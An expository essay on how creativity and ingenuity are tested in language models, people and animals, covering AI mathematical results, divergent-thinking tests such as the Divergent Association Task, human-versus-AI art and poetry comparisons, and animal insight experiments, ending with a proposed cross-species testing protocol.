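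The test covered only one invention, and it compared the models with a published success. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed too. To find out how the models compare with people, Epoch would need to give the same task to researchers who hadn't seen the paper. It would also need a new invention whenever the old one gets into the models' training data.

AI may have done so much better in mathematics for several reasons. A proof checker gives a definite answer, whereas the result of a training experiment depends partly on luck. The matrix and 3SUM results also came from unreleased models, which may be better than the two that Epoch tested. And Epoch reported its failures, while we don't know how many attempts in mathematics failed.

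### Solving a problem and posing one

People had posed all three mathematical problems long before AI solved them. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come on problems that Erdős posed. Posing a good problem seems to take a different kind of judgement from solving one. A solver can usually tell when she has finished, but someone choosing a problem has to guess whether the answer will be worth having before anyone knows what it is.

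The difference isn't absolute, because anyone solving a hard problem has to pose smaller ones along the way. To prove that 9/4 was the best possible exponent, OpenAI's model first proved a result about how hard it is to check whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this result was important in itself because it answered a question open since the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The model had chosen a valuable problem, but we don't know whether it recognised the value. Fleming's credit for penicillin rests largely on such recognition, because he saw that the mould mattered.

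Claude went further from its instructions in the 3SUM case. The employee asked it to improve some cryptographic constructions, and it ended up undermining the assumption behind them. Whether that assumption held was a better question than the employee's, but researchers already knew it was important, so Claude didn't have to work that out for itself.

Other systems choose their own research topics. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which thinks of ideas, tests them and writes papers about the results. One of its papers passed the first round of review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. However, the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this shows that the system can choose an acceptable topic, but not necessarily a very good one.

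Evidence conflicts on how much AI decides inside AI companies. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2026, describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Both could be true, because some decisions matter much more than others. If a person makes five decisions out of a hundred, and one of them is to work on cryptography, that decision sets the subject of the other ninety-five.

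We could more directly test the ability to pose problems by collecting new problems from people and from a model, hiding where they came from, and asking specialists which ones they would most like to see solved. Tracking which problems led to interesting work would be even more informative, but it could take a long time, as Erdős's question about points on a flat surface went unanswered for 80 years.

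## What happens when human creativity tests are given to language models

An idea's value can take decades to become clear, so psychologists usually measure creativity with short tests. Most of these measure divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas from one starting point. The tests were designed for people, but language models can take them too, and often score as well as people or better. It is less clear what a good score means for a model.

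### How the tests work

In the Alternative Uses Task, people get a few minutes to list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Researchers count the ideas and the categories they fall into, and rate how detailed and original they are. Using the brick as a paperweight scores higher for originality than building a house with it, which scores low. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a standard set of open-ended tasks, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event or finishing an incomplete drawing.

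Both tests have traditionally needed human raters, which makes them slow to score. In 2021 Jay Olson and colleagues published a quicker test, the Divergent Association Task. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. Names and technical terms don't count, and people shouldn't just look around the room for ideas. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024), people took about two minutes on average.

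A computer scores the list. It represents each word as a long row of numbers, which depend on the words that tend to appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar rows. The computer measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their rows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The score is

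100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of words

Suppose someone writes "cat", "dog" and "thimble", and the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog and 0.1 for each of the other pairs. The three distances are then 20, 90 and 90, and the score is their average, about 67. If "hurricane" replaces "dog" and has a similarity of 0.1 to both other words, the score rises to 90. These similarities are made up, and a real score usually uses the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs.

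### People against GPT-4

Early comparisons of people and models gave mixed results. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of them. In one, 42 psychology students gave more original answers than ChatGPT-3 on the Alternative Uses Task. In another, GPT-4 beat 24 undergraduates on a Torrance task. Several samples were small, and the models were improving from one study to the next.

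Two much larger comparisons used the Divergent Association Task. In *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024; final version in *Scientific Reports*, 2026), Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues compared 100,000 people with models including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. New Atlas also mentions Claude. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but highly creative people did clearly better than any model. According to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, the gap was wider for the top quarter of participants and wider still for the top tenth.

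Part of that gap comes from how the groups were selected. The top tenth of people will beat the average person on any test, so they will also beat a model that always performs like the average person. The result shows that many people can outscore a model's typical answer. Comparing the best with the best would also require selecting the top tenth of the model's answers.

Dawei Wang and colleagues published the other large comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science's *揭示人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的本质差异与协作潜力* (2025) reports 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, and names GPT-4 and DeepSeek among the models. An earlier notice from the Academy (2025) gives the number of models as nine. Telling a model to answer as a genius did not reliably help. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words, improved scores up to a point and then produced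 nonsense.

HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that people and models both averaged about 79 on a creativity test, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, and the models' only from 70 to 85. In random samples of 1,000 words from each group, the researchers found 577 different words from people and 181 from models.

The human average depends on who takes the test, so an average of 79 doesn't show whether models beat the average person. It is higher than the 76.95 averaged by Hubert and colleagues' participants but lower than the 80.86 averaged by a pooled sample of 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026).

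### Newer models

GPT-4 came out in 2023, so we can't learn much about current AI from either large comparison. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the Divergent Association Task to 55 models, including several from 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 91.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.6. The human average they used for comparison was 78.4.

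If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5.4's average answer would score higher than about 98% of the people in that comparison group, or about 95% of the people in Zhuo and colleagues' sample. So the finding that highly creative people are clearly ahead no longer holds on this test, although a few people still score above GPT-5.4's average. GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra models that Epoch tested.

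Larger models tend to score higher, but the gains seem to shrink as models grow. Zhuo and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 35 models, the largest more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and prompted each one 700 times. They found it again when the models wrote plot summaries for films. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so the researchers used estimates for those. The films were real, so a model may have remembered some of the plots.

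### Why the same score can mean different things

The Divergent Association Task is a modest guide to creativity even in people. Schapiro and colleagues point out that the main evidence for it is that its scores correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Task at about 0.3 to 0.5. Alternative Uses Task scores, in turn, correlate with people's reports of their own creative achievements at only about 0.17 to 0.22, which means they account for about 3% to 5% of the differences in those reports.

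A program can also do well in ways that people can't, and that few people would call creative. Someone who has just written "cat" has to pass over "dog" and "mouse" to reach an unrelated word like "thimble", which is presumably why the test is informative about people. A program can instead pick words from a dictionary. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that lists of randomly drawn nouns outscored every model they tested. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding the noun least similar, on average, to those already on its list. It scored 94.1, while the 55 models averaged 81.1.

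A language model might get a high score by remembering a good list, by working something like that simple program, or by having a general ability to connect distant ideas. Only the last should help it with other creative work. Schapiro and colleagues looked for such a benefit by comparing the models' test scores with their results on seven other benchmarks. Models that did well on the Divergent Association Task also tended to write better stories, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 on three writing benchmarks. This remained true after they adjusted for the models' general ability.

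The Remote Associates Test asks for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Models that did well on it also wrote better, but only because they were more capable overall. None of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers would be. Once the researchers adjusted for general ability, none predicted how good its scientific ideas were either.

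So the Divergent Association Task does measure something relevant in models, at least for writing, though the evidence is weaker because AI systems judged two of the three writing benchmarks. A test that works among people and among models may still not work for comparing the two. Among runners, a faster mile usually means a fitter athlete, and the same is true among cyclists, but a cyclist who beats a runner over a mile isn't necessarily fitter. Similarly, a model that scores 90 may be more creative than one that scores 80 without being more creative than a person who scores 80.

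Models may also have seen the answers before. Researchers often use a brick in the Alternative Uses Task, so lists of clever uses for one are easy to find. Schapiro and colleagues note existing evidence of this problem with the test. A person who thinks for the first time of using a brick as a paperweight has had a new idea in Boden's personal sense, but a model that gives the same answer may only be repeating it. Researchers can reduce the problem by using objects that are new to the test.

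Models seem to have learned about the Divergent Association Task, even though it has no answer key to leak. When Nakajima and colleagues asked models to maximise their score on the test, naming it but not explaining how it worked, most model families scored higher than with the normal instructions. Human scores may also be an imperfect measure of competence, since volunteers who spend two minutes on a test may not be trying very hard.

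### One model asked many times

Wang and colleagues counted the different words in samples from hundreds of people and only nine models. Nine people who answered the same question thousands of times would probably repeat themselves too. The comparison is not exact, though, because a person would remember earlier answers and try to vary them, while a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one.

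Schapiro and colleagues tested each model 40 times at each temperature, so we can see how much a single model repeats itself. The word counts below are for the standard temperature, and each model gave about 400 words in total. "Before tuning" means before developers trained the model to follow instructions.

| Model | Average score | Most repeated word | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 | "quasar", in 39 of 40 answers | 98 |
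| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6 | "justice", in all 40 | 131 |
| Command R+ | 87.7 | "galaxy", in 7 | 351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.0 | "basket", in all 40 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B before tuning | 82.0 | "food", in 3 | 341 |

Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, outscores the average person with nearly the same list every time. If a person gave that list once, we couldn't tell that it was the only one they could produce.

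HKU Bulletin's article attributes the models' sameness to learning from the same pool of words. That may help explain why different models resemble one another, but the last two rows of the table suggest that training to follow instructions is another reason a single model repeats itself. Across five small models, this training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words from 296 to 97. Before this training, the models had already learned from human text, and their answers were still varied. Command R+ shows that a tuned model can score well without repeating itself much.

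How much a model's repetition matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who wants one good list won't mind that the next person would get almost the same one. But if a hundred novelists ask the same model for a plot, their books may end up alike, even if each plot seems original on its own. In one comparison of 13 creative tasks, ten answers from a single model were together about as creative as the answers of eight to ten people. So repetition seems to be worse on some tasks than others.

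Domanti and colleagues found a narrower spread on the Alternative Uses Task as well. They compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students, divided into a more creative and a less creative group. GPT-4o was less original than the more creative group and more original than the less creative one. Its scores clustered around the human average, while the students produced both the best and the worst ideas.

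### Requiring the words to fit

Random words do well on the Divergent Association Task because it rewards only novelty, whereas the standard definition of creativity also requires value. Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word. The ten nouns must still be as different from each other as possible, but all must relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. If a model's words are closer to the cue than random words are, the model's score is again the average distance between its words.

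All the models passed, but their ranking changed. Smaller and cheaper models generally scored higher than the most advanced ones, which stayed closer to the cue and gave less varied words. When Schapiro and colleagues used this version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 68.6, although GPT-5.4 had led by almost 13 points on the original test. In a small human sample, people also kept less strictly to the cue than many of the advanced models did.

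Nakajima and colleagues suggest that the training that makes models more helpful and safer also makes them more predictable, though they haven't tested this. The ranking also depends on how they combine novelty with relevance. Once a model's words are relevant enough to pass the check, more relevance doesn't raise its score. Suppose one model scores 75 for novelty and 0.6 for relevance, and another scores 70 and 0.7. If both pass, the first model ranks higher. But multiplying the two scores, as Simonton would, puts the second ahead by 49 to 45.

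A more serious problem with the new version is that, in Schapiro and colleagues' comparison, its scores had almost no correlation with two of the three writing benchmarks and no significant correlation with the third. The original test, which ignores value, predicted all three. Nakajima and colleagues are right that creativity takes more than novelty. But closeness in meaning to a cue word may be a poor measure of value, since a good story often depends on words that have little to do with its title.

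### Drawings by artists, non-artists and AI

Researchers can also ask people to judge finished work, as Amabile did with collages, instead of scoring lists of words. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (2026), Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues gave 12 abstract shapes, such as a few lines and a dot, to 27 visual artists and 26 other people. For each shape, the participants imagined pictures that could include it, chose one and drew it on paper.

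The researchers then trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on these drawings to produce similar ones. In one condition they gave it the shape and a basic prompt, and in the other they added an idea from a human participant. Next, 255 people rated the drawings for originality, vividness, beauty, how much they liked them and how curious they felt about them. The raters didn't know that some of the drawings came from AI, and each drawing got at least 30 ratings.

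The artists' drawings scored highest. The non-artists' drawings came second, just ahead of those the AI made with human ideas, and those it made without human ideas came last by a wide margin. The non-artists scored significantly higher than the AI with human ideas on three of the five ratings, including originality, but the overall difference between these two groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Rondini and colleagues therefore describe them as level, though "almost level" would be more accurate.

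Rondini told Nautilus that the models have "no autonomous imagination process", at least for now. The experiment shows that this image generator, Stable Diffusion, was bad at coming up with something to draw. But it was built to turn descriptions into pictures, not to write the descriptions. A language model might have supplied them, and some commercial image generators already use one to rewrite the prompt. The experiment needed a third AI condition, in which the ideas came from a language model. Without it, we can't tell whether the drawings improved because the ideas came from humans or because the image generator was given any ideas at all.

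The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate the drawings. It rated AI drawings about as highly as human ones, and its originality ratings barely correlated with human raters' (0.13). After it saw examples of human ratings, its agreement with people rose to between 0.57 and 0.68, depending on the scale. Results that rely on an AI judge, including those from the two writing benchmarks that AI systems scored, therefore need checking against human judgements.

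### A poem about ashes

In *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2025), the psychologist and published poet Keith Holyoak compares one of his own poems with one by GPT-5. Both started from the same line in a television series, in which a dying prince says he must search the ashes of his mistakes for "a few golden specks of happiness". Holyoak's house had burned down a few months earlier, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of the neighbourhood. He worked on his poem on and off for three and a half months, while GPT-5 took less than half a minute to write its poem.

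Holyoak's poem alternates formal, rhyming stanzas with short fragments of memory, such as the first time he held his newborn son. GPT-5's poem is in rhyming couplets throughout, with lines like "Yet golden specks of joy will stay". Holyoak showed both poems to an experienced poet and critic and to an award-winning young poet, without telling them which was which. Both correctly identified the AI's poem and preferred Holyoak's. The younger poet called GPT-5's "pretty unoriginal and bland".

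The experts' reasons are more informative than their guesses, since two people tossing coins would both be right a quarter of the time. They noticed that the human poem had a more varied form and more than one voice, while the AI's was a string of abstract platitudes. Anyone who reads the two poems can check this. But the comparison used only one poem from each side, and the person who ran it wrote the human one. GPT-5 also had only one attempt and one sentence to work from. A fairer test would give it months of someone's notes and let it write many drafts, though we don't know whether the poem would be better.

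GPT-5 may also be better at reading poetry than writing it. Holyoak asked it to interpret his poem, which had never been online, and found nothing in its analysis to dispute. GPT-5 recognised the function of the contrast between the two forms, but it didn't try anything similar in its own poem. The prompt asked only for 18 lines inspired by the prince's words, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 could have written a more ambitious poem if asked.

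Expert and ordinary readers may also prefer different poems. Holyoak cites a 2024 study in which non-experts preferred AI poems to human ones, apparently because the AI poems were simpler. They also tended to assume that people had written the poems they liked. So a panel of ordinary readers might well have chosen GPT-5's poem, and the result of this kind of test depends heavily on who judges it.

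Holyoak argues that AI art will always be fake, just as a mark in the sand is not a footprint unless a foot made it. His experiment can't support that claim, because if art is by definition the authentic expression of a human being, GPT-5's poem would have been fake even if both experts had preferred it.

### What the "AI" label does

The people who rated the drawings and the poems did not know which ones came from AI. This matters because knowing can change the ratings. In March 2023, researchers asked 1,342 people in the United States to read one of six short poems, all written by ChatGPT. They told some readers that ChatGPT was the author and told others, chosen at random, that the author was "a poet". Everyone then rated the poem's creativity, its quality and how much they enjoyed it, on scales from 1 to 7.

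Readers who knew that ChatGPT had written the poem gave lower ratings on all three scales. The words were the same, so the label must have caused the difference. The effect was small, though. For creativity, the label accounted for about 0.9% of the variation in ratings (*F*(1, 1330) = 12.07, and 12.07 / (12.07 + 1330) ≈ 0.009). Nearly all the rest came from other differences between readers, such as their tastes.

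The same researchers ran fifteen more experiments, and the label didn't always have the same effect. In one with 2,755 readers, it had no clear effect on creativity ratings but reduced enjoyment. In another, 2,753 people read short pieces of fiction, and the label lowered all three ratings. It also made readers think less effort had gone into the writing. When the researchers adjusted for perceived effort, the penalty disappeared.

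An effect this small would not explain a large gap between human and AI work, but it could easily change which is rated higher when the two are close. The difference between the non-artists' drawings and those the AI made from human ideas was also small, so it helps that the raters didn't know AI was involved.

On the product view, the label effect is a bias. Someone who thinks creativity depends on the process can defend the readers, because learning that a poem took seconds to write is a reason to think less creativity went into it. But this defence covers only the creativity ratings and doesn't explain why the same words should be of lower quality when ChatGPT wrote them.

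## How to test ingenuity in animals, people and machines alike

Animals can't take verbal tests, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, or explain how they got an idea, so researchers have tested their ingenuity with practical problems, usually by putting food where the animal can't get it in the ordinary way. Several of the most famous results looked less impressive once other researchers worked out what the animals might already have known. Tests of machines have the same problem, because the machine may have encountered the solution before.

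### Chimpanzees, pigeons and a banana

From 1914 to 1920, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife. The University of Auckland's *Life stories of famous problem-solving chimps revealed* (2026) recounts how one of them, Sultan, fitted two bamboo sticks together to reach a banana outside his cage. In another experiment, Köhler put a banana out of reach in one corner of a room and left a small crate a few metres away. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana but couldn't reach it. One of them then paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate near the banana, and jumped from it to grab the banana. Köhler thought the pause and the sudden, smooth solution showed insight rather than trial and error.

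But these chimpanzees had grown up in the wild, so Köhler couldn't know what they had already learned about moving things and climbing on them. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, avoided this problem by giving the same task to pigeons, which don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach something else. The researchers could therefore teach each skill separately and know which birds had it. They taught some birds to push a small box towards a green spot on the wall, with no banana present, and to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot.

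| What the pigeons had learned | What they did in the test |
|---|---|
| To push towards a target, climb and peck, and not to jump or fly at the banana | All four pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it |
| To push towards a target, climb and peck | The only bird jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem |
| To push aimlessly, climb and peck | Both pushed the box all over the floor, and one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
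| To climb and peck, but not to push | Neither pushed the box |
| To peck, but not to climb | Neither reached the banana, even with the box already below it |

The successful pigeons first looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then rather suddenly started pushing. Epstein and colleagues explained most of this by habit. Pushing the box under the banana produced a familiar sight, and the birds had learned to climb and peck when they saw it. The researchers couldn't fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, which had never been rewarded.

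This weakens Köhler's argument, because a pause followed by a sudden solution can apparently come from linking habits together. The pigeons still did something new, though. Epstein later described a pigeon that had been separately taught to open a door, and that solved the problem when the box was behind one (*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, 1987). We can say how far these birds went beyond their training, which we can't do for Sultan. The aimless pushers also show how well a bird can do by luck once it has the necessary movements.

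### Rewarding porpoises for doing something new

In the early 1960s, trainers at an oceanarium in Hawaii wanted to show audiences how they began teaching a dolphin a new behaviour, so they had to reward something different in each show. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) reports that a rough-toothed dolphin named Malia then began to offer new behaviours of her own. She coasted on her back with her tail in the air, swam in corkscrews and drew lines in the silt with her fin.

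Karen Pryor and colleagues repeated the procedure with a younger dolphin, Hou, and published the results in 1969 as a study of a "creative porpoise". As Kuczaj and Eskelinen explain, the dolphins had to learn that trainers would reward only behaviour they hadn't rewarded before. Early on, Hou performed the same circling routine 25 times in a row without a reward. On the sixteenth day she suddenly became very active, did a flip 44 times and produced three other actions the trainers hadn't seen before. The training ended after 33 sessions, when her behaviour had become too complex to describe.

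It isn't clear that Hou learned a rule. Animals generally vary their behaviour more when rewards stop, so a trainer who stops rewarding old tricks may get new ones from an animal that hasn't learned any rule. A dolphin that moves more will also make more new movements by chance. The trainers sometimes had to reward old behaviour to keep Hou going. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, questions whether the study shows that trainers can reinforce novelty itself. It would have helped to test a second dolphin that got as many fish as Hou at the same moments, whatever it was doing. If it had varied its behaviour as much as Hou did, the reward for novelty wouldn't explain the change.

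Hou's actions were new for her but normal for her species, whereas the trainers had never seen any dolphin do what Malia did. More recently, researchers trained twelve bottlenose dolphins to vary their behaviour in response to a hand signal. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative* scores them on how many different behaviours they produced and how varied, complex and original those behaviours were. These categories come from research on human creativity, so the test is effectively an Alternative Uses Task in which dolphins find different ways to use their bodies.

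### Betty's hook

In 2002 a New Caledonian crow named Betty needed a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* recounts that her mate had flown off with the hooked wire. Betty bent a straight piece into a hook and used that instead. Textbooks presented this as a spontaneous invention because nobody had seen wild crows of her species bend their tools.

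In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) reported that 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from twigs, and that ten of the crows deliberately bent at least some of them. One wedged the stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty, the captive crow known for bending wire into a hook, had done with her wire. Betty had spent her early life in the wild, so she may have been following a routine she already had.

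Rutz and colleagues don't claim that Betty the crow bent the wire out of habit. Eight of the eighteen crows in their study never bent a tool, so we can't assume that Betty had done so before her experiment. In later experiments with aluminium strips, she developed new bending techniques over several trials and also straightened strips that were too curved, which is harder to explain by a fixed routine. Rutz and colleagues suggest a simple control that the original experiment lacked, a task that Betty could solve without bending the wire. If she had bent it anyway, habit would be the better explanation. They also think that a similar feat by rooks is now stronger evidence than Betty's, because rooks aren't known to use tools for foraging in the wild.

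Children are surprisingly bad at finding solutions that they are able to carry out. Carr, Kendal and Flynn (2016), in *Eureka!*, describe an experiment in which children aged 3 to 11 had to make a hook from a pipe cleaner to lift a bucket out of a tube. The youngest mostly failed, but nearly all the children succeeded after someone showed them how. In another task, children had to pour water into a narrow tube to float a peanut to the top, and only 8% of four-year-olds thought of it, compared with 58% of eight-year-olds. A crow that makes a hook isn't necessarily more ingenious than a four-year-old who fails to, because the crow may have experience with hooks that the child lacks.

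### Stones in a tube of water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Researchers have turned this into an experiment in which a worm floats out of reach in a tube and the bird has stones to drop in. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014), Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues found that New Caledonian crows preferred a tube of water to a tube of sand, and sinking objects to floating ones. The crows failed when they had to account for the tubes' width. The researchers concluded that the crows had a sophisticated but incomplete understanding of how objects displace water.

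Each stone dropped into water brings the worm a little closer, so a bird could learn what works without understanding why. *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm* (Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) combined data from five articles and analysed the birds' choices stone by stone. Twenty-two birds chose between water and sand. At the start, their estimated odds of choosing water were 0.53 to 1, or about 35%, which wasn't significantly different from guessing. The odds then rose by about 4% with each stone. At that rate, a typical bird would need about 16 stones to reach an even chance of choosing water and about 40 to pass 70%.

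The birds chose water about 83% of the time right after dropping a stone into water, but only about 40% of the time right after dropping one into sand. Hennefield and colleagues infer that the birds learned from success but not from failure, which would be odd if they were reasoning about volume. Part of the difference may come from a habit of repeating the last choice. But birds that understood the problem from the beginning probably wouldn't have started so slowly.

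Hennefield and colleagues also looked for transfer, meaning that experience with one version of the task helps with the next. They found no significant effect. When they left out the versions that most birds couldn't solve, the odds of a good choice rose by 43% with each later task, but the result just missed significance (*p* = 0.06), and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from no improvement to a doubling. So we don't know whether the birds transferred what they learned.

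One version of the task, the U-tube task, counts against the view that feedback explains everything. Stones dropped into one of two tubes raise the worm in a third, through a connection the bird can't see. A bird that only learned which choice brings the worm closer should manage this, but just one of twelve did. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) reports the first success by any animal. But if each bird has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of twelve passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The feedback may also be harder to notice because the worm rises in a different tube from the one the bird is using.

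A better control is to hide the feedback. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* reports that children succeed without it and suggests adapting the method for animals. Without this control, children and birds are difficult to compare. According to *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition*, children usually get three to five trials and birds get fifteen to twenty, so the birds have a large advantage if learning happens with every stone.

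Hennefield and colleagues conclude that these experiments can't distinguish trial-and-error learning from higher reasoning. But inventors learn by trial and error too, so a test of ingenuity only has to show that the subject found a solution in far fewer attempts than blind search would need.

### Definitions that don't mention humans

A shared test also needs a definition that can apply to any system. *Animal and human innovation* raises the question of what definition could cover a new scientific theory, a child struggling with a puzzle and an animal changing its diet. Biologists used to count a behaviour as an innovation if it was new in a population, but that made the count depend on how many animals they watched and for how long. In *Animal innovation defined and operationalized*, Ramsey, Bastian and van Schaik (2007) instead require that the behaviour is new to the individual, that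 the individual learned it, and that neither copying nor the environment can fully explain it.

Ramsey and Meneganzin's *Multilevel Innovativeness and Cross-Species Comparisons* doesn't count a cow as innovating if it eats a new kind of grass because that grass is growing there. A raven that finds a new way to keep cool in a heatwave may be innovating, because it could have responded differently. An innovation must also be learned, meaning that the behaviour has a lasting effect. Any other new behaviour is improvisation. An AI agent that invents a method and loses it when the conversation ends has therefore improvised, even if the method is brilliant. The definition doesn't require success, so it covers more than ingenuity. People also have to decide how finely to divide up behaviour, and Ramsey and colleagues admit that the line between innovation and other behaviour is partly arbitrary.

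The American psychologist William James offered a criterion closer to ingenuity in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If you put a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings press against the card and stay there. If you build a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs over it. Romeo can change his path to reach the same end, which the filings can't do. To measure how well a system reaches the same end by different means, we can add obstacles and count how many it gets past. Obstacles that require a detour, where the system has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, are especially informative.

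The biologist Michael Levin applies James's criterion to cells and tissues. Levin and colleagues disrupted the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, many of these organs moved along unusual paths and ended up roughly where they belonged. Levin argues that people are good at noticing intelligence in medium-sized things that move at medium speeds, but easily miss it elsewhere. However, a human observer still has to decide that a normal face is the tadpole's goal. We also can't easily tell whether the tadpole found a new solution or evolution had already supplied a general method for correcting faces.

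The computer scientist François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, the measure is

difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. If two systems learn a new game equally well, and one needed ten practice rounds and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent, as long as it didn't have more built-in knowledge. This prevents a system from scoring well just because its developers trained it on everything. Nobody can calculate the exact values, however, because Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest possible program, which no general method can find.

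Chollet also created a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids change and has to work out the rule. The puzzles assume basic knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist. Chollet chose human knowledge as the common reference point, so the puzzles suit children better than crows. Results also depend on how much computing a system can use. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on one version, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. A fair test therefore has to limit attempts and computing as well as experience.

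Two tests named after Ada Lovelace were designed for machines. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the first in 2001. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, and if its designers can't explain how it did so from its structure and the knowledge they gave it. This measures what the designers don't understand as much as what the machine can do. Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network produces a particular sentence, so on a strict reading even a dull sentence passes. If scientists later learned to trace it, the same machine would stop counting as creative. The test doesn't fit a crow or a child, since neither has a designer.

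In Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test, from 2014, a machine has to make something that meets a list of requirements. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A human judge picks the requirements and decides whether the result meets them, while a referee rules out requests that an average person couldn't meet. The standard therefore depends on human language and ability. But adding requirements is a good way to make memorised answers useless. If each of six unrelated requirements is met by one story in ten, only about one story in a million meets all six.

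### A common protocol

None of these definitions provides a complete test of ingenuity, but together with the animal experiments they suggest one. It has seven parts:

1. State the goal in advance, including what counts as reaching it. Pryor and Chase describe an experiment that rewarded budgerigars for making calls unlike their last few. One bird met the requirement by pecking the wall. The researchers need to decide beforehand whether that would count.
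2. Block the familiar route. First check that the subject can reach the goal by it, which also shows that it wants the reward. Later, open the route again to see whether the subject uses its new method only when it needs to, as Rutz and colleagues wished someone had done with Betty.
3. Record what the subject has met before, including what its species does in the wild. Nobody can list everything in a language model's training data, so an AI agent needs problems written after its training, or a withheld invention like the one Epoch AI used.
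4. Set a budget of attempts, and for AI a limit on computing. Ramsey and Meneganzin point out that someone who fishes every weekend may catch more in a year than a better angler who fishes for only a few weeks.
5. Measure how well random search does with the actions that the subject can perform.
6. Repeat the test with different problems, because solving one could be luck.
7. Add transfer problems that look different but yield to the same idea, and a few that look similar but don't.

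Random search makes it possible to use one standard for very different bodies. If a random action succeeds with probability *q*, then *k* random attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

A child's hands can do more things to a box than a crow's beak can, so a random action by the child may be less likely to be the right one. We can adjust for this by giving each subject the number of attempts in which random search would solve about 20% of the problems. To estimate *q* for a crow, researchers could film what crows do with empty boxes and have a computer pick from those actions at random.

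### An illustration

Suppose researchers test one crow, one six-year-old and one AI agent, each on 20 problems. The crow has to get food out of boxes, the child has to get stickers out of larger boxes, and the agent controls a robot in a simulated workshop. Before the test, someone who won't see the results marks any problems whose solution the subject has probably encountered before. All the numbers below are invented.

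| | Crow | Child | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | Pull a string | Turn a handle | Use the robot's gripper |
| How the researchers block it | Remove the string | Jam the handle | Switch off the gripper |
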